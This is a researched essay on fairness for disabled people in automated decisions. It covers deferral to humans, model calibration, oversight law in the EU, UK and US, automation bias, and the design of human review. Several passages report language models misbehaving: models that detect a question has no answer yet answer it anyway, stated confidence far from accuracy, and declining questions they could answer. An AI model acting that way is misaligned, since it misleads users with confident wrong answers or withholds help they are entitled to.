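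Equal coverage does not ensure equal treatment either. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave people sets of possible answers to help them decide. Equalising coverage across groups made outcomes less equal than ordinary conformal prediction did, while equalising set size made outcomes more equal. This is probably because people get less help from a longer list.

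### Learning when a human would do better

A system can be unsure about a caller whom the receptionist would not understand either. Learning to defer takes this into account. In the version by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the training data contain past cases, the right answers and the human's own decisions. Training produces a classifier and a rule for referral together. The ideal rule is to refer a case when

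probability that the human is right ≥ probability that the model's best answer is right

If the model has a 70 per cent chance of being right about a call and the receptionist has a 95 per cent chance, the call goes to the receptionist. If the receptionist has only a 60 per cent chance, the system keeps it. A fixed confidence threshold of 80 per cent would refer the call in both cases.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their training method leads to the ideal rule if it has unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. The proof does not show how close a real system will come. They also show why the classifier and the rule for referring cases to a human should be trained together. In their example, a simple classifier cannot fit two groups at once, but the human judges one of them perfectly, so the classifier does best to specialise in the other group and leave the first to the human.

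That would suit a practice whose receptionist understands callers with dysarthria well. But the system has to learn from records how accurate the receptionist is, and a few such calls would give only a rough estimate. The correct answers used to measure a person's accuracy must also come from somewhere other than that person's own decisions. If an employer treats its interviewers' past ratings as correct, the interviewers will appear to make no mistakes.

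*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that also chooses which expert should handle a case and what information that expert should receive. A practice might use it to refer a caller with aphasia to a speech therapist and send the therapist the recording.

### What language models' confidence is worth

Language models have usable signals of doubt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence calculated from four models' internal probabilities predicted when they would abstain. The confidence the models stated in words differed from their accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, compared with 3 to 11 points for the internal measure after calibration.

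Models do not always abstain when they should. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could detect that a question had no answer but answered it anyway. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), leading models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions but almost never on a medical set, and larger models were no better. Models also sometimes abstain when they could answer. When *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) removed the option "Unknown", models correctly answered about 66 per cent of the questions they had declined, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

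Tests on medical cases suggest that a model's confidence can be especially unreliable when a case is unusual. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model that was usually right and, if anything, too cautious. When a patient had moderate signs of Alzheimer-type decline but other information conflicted with them, the model was right in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73 per cent. Nine trials are very few, but the model's overall calibration did not reveal the problem. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, asked three low- to mid-priced models to rate their confidence on 78 skin cases. The ratings were too high and hardly varied with the difficulty of the case, so a clinic could not use them to choose which patients a dermatologist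 should see.

*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) found that the confidence of Whisper, a speech recognition model, was fairly accurate on clean and moderately noisy recordings, but that Whisper more often gave high confidence to wrong words as the noise increased. Noise differs from dysarthria, so this finding is only a reason to test recordings of disabled speakers. Those tests should use real speech. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) first used synthetic speech to study why models rarely abstain when a recording lacks the answer, but the explanation it drew from synthetic speech did not hold for natural speech.

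The most detailed recent measurements concern languages that are rare in training data. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82 per cent of the time in English, but only 60 per cent in the African languages. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6 per cent of the African-language questions on average. If its confidence scores had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the model could have answered 50.8 per cent.

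Recalibration, which adjusts confidence scores to match actual accuracy, cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 43 percentage points to about 5. But it did not change how the answers ranked by confidence, so the scores still could not be used to pick which ones to refer to a person. The models' confidence also ranked answers poorly on the hardest English questions, so the cause may be difficulty rather than language itself.

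The problem also affects newer commercial models. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) had GPT-6 Luna judge how the two sentences in a pair relate. Among the half of its answers with the highest confidence, 8 per cent were wrong in English and 29 per cent in Urdu.

### Two ways for referral to fail

A system can make a confident wrong decision and never refer it to a person, or it can refer the same people again and again. *XDecideBench* (2026) found both patterns after fitting thresholds on English to keep errors at about 5 per cent. On sentence pairs, the error rate among the decisions that six models kept rose to between 7.8 and 12.4 per cent in German and French, and higher still in languages with little text on the web. Conformal sets contained the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time in English, but only 65 to 76 per cent of the time in those languages. On requests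 to a digital assistant, errors stayed near the target, but the models kept fewer decisions than in English, with one keeping 46.8 per cent in English and 10.8 per cent in Swahili.

Constant referral can disadvantage people even though a human makes the decision. If the phone line refers 5 per cent of most people's calls but 80 per cent of calls from someone with dysarthria, that person will wait for the receptionist 16 times as often as most callers.

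Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that this may be unlawful in the United Kingdom. They use hypothetical examples from lending and criminal justice to describe how abstention creates two tracks, with longer waits and less consistent decisions for people whose cases are referred to a human. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Under their argument, which is not a court ruling, an organisation would have to show why it could not use a less harmful alternative, such as recalibration or separate thresholds for different groups.

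The researchers prefer "selective friction", in which a human sees the model's prediction in every case, with a yellow flag if the prediction is uncertain, so everyone goes through the same process. They acknowledge that a flag might encourage a biased reviewer to overrule a favourable prediction. Selective friction also requires a human to decide every case, so it would not suit a phone line meant to spare the receptionist most calls. And a flag would not appear when the model is confident but wrong.

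### A route that the person can open

A stricter threshold usually catches more mistakes but sends more atypical people to the queue, and it still misses errors made with very high confidence. The person being assessed may have the information the system lacks. For example, an applicant knows that they use a screen reader, and someone who needs help to get out of bed knows that 30 hours of care a week is not enough.

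People therefore also need a way to reach a human themselves, however confident the system is. Suppose the phone line would misjudge 100 calls and its confidence threshold catches 40 of them. If half of the other 60 callers notice the mistake and press a key for the receptionist, the practice will catch 70. Callers whom the system nearly always refers to the receptionist could press the same key at the start, without having to fail first.

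The machine still needs to refer cases itself because people cannot challenge errors they do not know about, and a caller may not realise they are in the routine queue.

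## Human fallback: what the rules require and what makes it work

Reaching a human helps only if that person can change the outcome. Many laws now call for human involvement in automated decisions, but "human involvement" covers at least four different duties.

Suppose an employer invites a deaf applicant to an automated video interview. Oversight means that someone monitors how the system treats applicants in general and can stop it. An alternative lets this applicant avoid the system, for example by meeting a recruiter with an interpreter present. An accommodation keeps her in the automated interview but changes it, perhaps by adding a human captioner. Review means that a person reconsiders the decision if she is rejected.

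An organisation can provide one of these and neglect the others. The person overseeing the system may never hear of this applicant, and a review that takes three months is too late to get her the job if somebody else has already started it.

Telling people about the software is a separate duty. Since January 2026, Ontario has generally required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in public job advertisements that they use AI to screen applicants. Canadian HR Reporter's *Does your hiring AI comply with accessibility law, not just privacy law?* (2026) points out that an employer can do this and still use an assessment that does not work with a screen reader.

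### Who must oversee the system

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed oversight rules. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, examinations and eligibility for public benefits.

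These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 also gives the deaf applicant no right that she can invoke herself. Under Article 86, if a decision that relies on a high-risk system seriously affects her, she can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the employer does not have to reconsider it. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unlikely to help many people before the postponed rules apply.

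The United Kingdom has no comparable act. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, along with a new regulator, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee warned that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. It said a reviewer needs enough information and independence to reach a conclusion that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Tom Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) that the reviewer must also have enough time, and permission to act on that conclusion.

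The committee also wants prior approval for high-risk systems, a duty to tell people when AI is in use, and a ban on software that infers emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). None of this is law, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's two-month deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

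### The right to a second decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may use such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has given explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

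The UK had almost the same rule, which Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes as largely a prohibition. Parliament replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, with effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations can now let a machine make most significant decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

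A stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. A machine may make these decisions alone only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law requires the decision and there is a substantial public interest. This gives more protection to someone whose file records a disability than to someone whose disability shows only in their response times, unless a court treats response times as health data too.

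Under British and European law, the right to human intervention applies only if no human was meaningfully involved in the original decision. If a recruiter properly considers each score before rejecting an applicant, the applicant has no right to a review under these provisions. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on London local government, notes that many such decisions are still subject to review or transparency duties under other laws. But if the recruiter only glances at the score and the employer calls this meaningful involvement, the applicant may get neither a proper decision nor a review.

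The EU's Court of Justice limited this problem in December 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. In the UK, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, and the data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

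Colorado has written a definition into its statute. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- know enough about the system's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors to understand that output.

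The law covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. After an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to explain the technology's role and how to request a review. It must make these notices reasonably accessible to disabled people.

The right has large gaps, however. The organisation must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". People can have wrong facts corrected, but not scores or predictions, so an applicant could have a wrong date in her work history corrected but would need the review to challenge a low rating. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The law also exempts identity checks for fraud prevention, so it would not help someone whose bank's app rejects their face.

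These duties start on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026) wrote in *A view from DC* that the date still stood on 20 November. The state was still working on the detailed rules in October. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve more months after the final rules appear, or for a staged start, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". If an employer's reviewers carelessly approve every score, the violation might be neither egregious nor intentional.

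### Accommodation: changing the test

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for the known limitations of a qualified applicant or employee, unless this would cause undue hardship. If someone has an impairment that affects their senses, hand movements or speech, the employer must also choose and administer tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested and not the impairment. The exception is a test of the impaired ability itself. An employer that times a reasoning test would therefore have to allow for the extra time a screen reader adds, but could still test how fast a live captioner types.

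California's regulations on automated hiring tools apply this principle to games, puzzles and software that analyses a face or voice. According to a passage quoted by the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, a system that measures "skill, dexterity, reaction time" may discriminate against people with certain disabilities unless the employer provides reasonable accommodation.

Two other provisions would help an applicant prove what happened. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) requires employers to keep the data that go into and come out of such systems for four years. Evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is also relevant in a discrimination case, as are the quality and scope of the tests and the employer's response to the results. If an employer never tried its assessment on disabled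 people, that may be used against it.

UK law also requires reasonable adjustments, which makes disability different from other protected characteristics. An employer that gives every applicant the same test usually avoids direct discrimination, but it can still breach this duty if a disabled applicant needed something different. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, conclude that fairness for disabled people needs its own approach. They also find that enforcement is weak in practice because it relies on individuals to complain, bring a case and risk the costs.

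Most duties to accommodate depend on what the organisation knows. A British employer has to make adjustments only for someone it knows, or ought to know, is disabled, although organisations that serve the public must plan ahead for disabled people in general. An American employer may ask for medical evidence if the disability is not obvious. A disabled applicant must therefore often choose between taking a test that will misjudge her and disclosing a disability that may count against her. She may not know that the test will misjudge her, since few employers explain what their software measures.

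### A way round the system

Alternatives have the weakest legal backing, although they would solve problems that accommodation can't. For example, changing the lighting or the instructions won't help someone whose face the software can't register.

The clearest official model of a fallback is for identity checks. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), revised in 2025, apply to federal agencies' online services. At the middle of three security levels, they set out a biometric route and a non-biometric one. In the non-biometric route, a person might return a code sent to an address that the service has confirmed. The guidelines also describe a "trusted referee", a trained staff member who can make a risk-based decision about someone unable to meet the usual requirements.

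A referee can accept evidence other than the selfie and passport photograph that the software compared. Someone reviewing a failed face match with only those two images would be repeating the software's task.

Elsewhere, the rules often don't cover face checks. The EU's AI Act does not class a one-to-one identity check as a high-risk biometric system, and Colorado exempts such checks when their purpose is fraud prevention. Lawmakers had reasons for this, since checking one face is less intrusive than searching a crowd, and an easy way around the check would help fraudsters. But the exemptions mean that people whom apps and passport gates fail to recognise must rely mostly on general disability law.

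### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argues that most of them give people a task that research suggests they cannot reliably perform. The policies may also do harm, because a government can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

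Experiments on automation bias support the first part of this argument. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
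| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see every image, yet even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The test was artificial and had an unusually high share of bad suggestions, but a reviewer of job applications typically has less training and weaker evidence. *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), estimated from several studies of computer advice, mostly in medicine, that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. The effect is therefore real, but its size varies greatly.

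Similar behaviour occurs outside experiments. A House of Lords committee found evidence that users of new technology in the justice system often failed to engage meaningfully with its output, according to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies*. The committee gave no rate.

A reviewer may also lack the experience to spot an error about an atypical person. Unlike a radiologist, who knows what a tumour looks like, a recruiter may never have met anyone who communicates through a speech-generating device. If the software marks such a person down for long pauses, the recruiter may believe the low score because they also find the pauses odd.

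### Why reversal rates are hard to interpret

Review changes few decisions if few people appeal, even when most appeals succeed. KFF, a US health research organisation, found that private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the denials, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so review changed fewer than one denial in ten. The figures cover decisions by people as well as software.

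People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the high success rate does not mean that four-fifths of all denials were wrong. Some appeals succeed because a doctor sends a missing document, and an insurer might also reverse a denial to avoid an argument, so the rate does not show that the reversals were right either. The same uncertainty applies to the budgets that Idaho's staff raised on reconsideration.

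A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, since it could come from an accurate system or from reviewers who approve everything. To tell these apart, an organisation needs two figures: the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, *c*, and the share of right decisions that they spoil, *f*. If a share *w* of the decisions were wrong to begin with, review reduces the error rate by

*wc* − (1 − *w*)*f*

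Suppose reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions and wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the right ones. If they check 1,000 decisions, of which 2 per cent are wrong, they correct 10 and wrongly overturn about 10, so the number of wrong decisions barely changes. If automation bias means they correct only 20 per cent of the wrong decisions, but they still overturn 1 per cent of the right ones, they correct 4 and wrongly overturn about 10, leaving more wrong decisions than there were before the review.

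Now suppose the same reviewers look at 1,000 decisions that people have challenged, and 30 per cent of these are wrong. They correct 150 wrong decisions and change 7 correct ones to wrong ones. Review works far better here, although the reviewers are no more skilled, because the people affected have pointed out where errors are likely.

An organisation can estimate *c* and *f* by mixing past cases with known answers into the reviewers' work and attaching a deliberately wrong score to some of them. The sample should include atypical people, because reviewers who catch ordinary mistakes may still miss mistakes about such people.

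### The case that review can work

Green's critique applies most strongly when a human reviewer has only the information the system had and sees the system's answer before forming a judgment. Better designs give the reviewer more information.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores. The staff did not know this, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had also heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, which probably helped them notice that the score did not fit. This was a natural experiment in a real workplace, but the staff were trained and their job had always been to judge cases themselves.

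How much reviewers rely on AI advice also depends on when they see it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a task with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation with the advice did. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, so an organisation that chooses its review software by asking staff which version they prefer may get one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

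Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. But when people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to do better than either. This is a reason to send people the cases they judge better than the AI does, rather than add a human to every decision. Cases involving atypical people will often be among these, provided the reviewer can talk to the person or see their work.

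None of these experiments tested reviewers on disabled people whom a system had misjudged. The reason to expect review to help them is that a human can ask a question and accept an answer that was not on the form.

### Five thousand hours

Review also needs enough staff. Suppose a benefits agency decides a million cases a year by machine and refers 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, to a person. At 15 minutes each, those cases take 5,000 hours, which is enough work for about three full-time reviewers who each spend 1,600 hours a year on cases.

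Three salaries are a small cost for a million decisions, but 15 minutes may only be enough to read a file. If a fair decision requires a conversation, perhaps with an interpreter, and a look at new documents, it might take an hour and a half. The agency would then need 19 reviewers. If it hires only three, it will either build up a queue or press its reviewers to agree with the machine, because agreeing is the fastest way to close a case.

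A queue can become long even if the agency has just enough staff on paper. For one reviewer, with cases that arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula gives

average time to a decision = time per case / (1 − share of the reviewer's time in use)

With 15-minute cases and a reviewer who is busy 80 per cent of the time, people wait an average of 75 minutes for a decision. At 95 per cent the average is five hours, and at 99 per cent it is 25 working hours. Several reviewers sharing a queue would shorten the wait, but they still need some idle time, and a manager who treats it as waste will make people wait longer.

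The 2 per cent budget is large compared with any rare group. A condition that affects 0.2 per cent of people would account for about 2,000 of the million cases, so the agency could send every one of them to a human and still have 18,000 places left. If it referred cases at random, only 40 of the 2,000 would reach a person. The agency's main obstacle is identifying those 2,000 cases rather than paying for their review, so people need to be able to refer themselves.

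### Oversight that loosens before a rare patient arrives

Some organisations have humans check every decision at first, then reduce the checks as evidence builds up. Utah approved such a plan in 2026 for a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

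This is a sensible way to find common faults. If the system mishandled one patient in ten, the physicians would almost certainly notice within the first 100 patients. But if a rare condition affects 0.2 per cent of people, and patients arrive independently, the chance that at least one of the first 100 has it is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. For the first 500 it is about 63 per cent. The physicians will therefore probably see nobody with the condition while they still approve prescriptions in advance, and the chance that they will still have seen nobody with it when they switch to samples is more than one in three. It would take about 1,500 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one person with the condition.

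Seeing one such patient may not be enough either, because the system must make a mistake with that patient and the physician must notice it. If the system makes a mistake with 30 per cent of people who have the condition, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 6 per cent among the first 100 patients and about 26 per cent among the first 500.

Weekly samples are slower still. Suppose the service grew to 1,000 patients a week and physicians checked 50 of them at random. About two patients a week would have the condition, but each sample would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Physicians would need about seven weeks of samples to have an even chance of checking one.

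The stakes in Utah are modest because the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. The same schedule would be much riskier for a system that set insulin doses. In either case, the number of patients so far is a poor measure of how much the overseers have learned about rare ones. A better schedule would loosen the checks separately for different kinds of patient. Prescriptions for otherwise healthy young adults could stop needing a physician's approval after the first 100, while those for people with an unusual skin condition or combination of medicines would still need it until physicians had seen enough such cases. The system would have to recognise which group each patient belongs to, so the company should also recruit patients with rare conditions for tests and let any patient ask for a physician.

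### What a working fallback needs

People must be able to find the human route and use it without passing through the part of the system that fails them. A phone line that asks callers to say "agent" is useless to someone whose speech it cannot recognise, and a help page that opens only after a successful face check is useless to someone who fails the check. The organisation should offer the route by phone, in writing and in person, and tell people about it at the start, at every later stage and in the letter that gives the result. It can check that the route works by asking disabled testers to reach a human and timing them.

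Nobody should have to reveal a diagnosis to reach a human, so the simplest rule is to let anyone choose one and not ask why. Employers and agencies that worry too many people will do so can run a trial, and the figures above suggest that many services could afford it if one person in 50 did. If staff need to prepare, they can ask what would help, such as written questions or extra time. Not asking for a diagnosis also reduces a conflict that Binns and Kirkham identify, in which data protection law restricts the use of disability status in a decision while equality law may require an organisation to take account of it.

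A fraudster may choose the human route for an identity check because it looks easier. Organisations should make that route as secure as the automated one by using different evidence and trained staff. Making it unpleasant would deter honest people as well.

For the applicant, the human route should take no longer than the automated one. An organisation can measure this as the time from a person's first attempt to their final answer, and should look at the slowest tenth of cases as well as the average. If some delay is unavoidable, the person should not be worse off for it. An employer can hold the vacancy open, and a care agency can keep paying for existing hours of care during an appeal. Dignity is harder to measure, but staff should not treat a request for a human as a sign of cheating or incompetence.

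Reviewers need evidence that the system did not have. Colorado's reference to primary evidence is a good start, but the only "available" evidence may be the recording that the software misread. By talking to the person or looking at a sample of their work, reviewers may learn what the software got wrong. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers should form a view before seeing the score. The person affected also needs to see the evidence, but Idaho's appeals process prevented this.

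Reviewers must also be free to disagree with the system, which the nurses in Arkansas were not. A subtler limit is to require a written justification only when reviewers overrule the system, which makes agreeing less work. Requiring reasons for both decisions removes this incentive to agree. Managers should not set a target for the reversal rate, high or low, and they should judge reviewers on cases with known answers.

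Reviewers should report each error they correct to the people who test and maintain the system. Those people need to know what failed, for example that a four-second silence ended the recording, but rarely need the affected person's name or diagnosis. They can then add similar cases to the tests and search past decisions for other people with the same problem, most of whom will not have appealed. In Arkansas, Ethel Jacobs's case revealed missing diabetes rules that had affected many other people in the programme, and restoring her hours did not help them.
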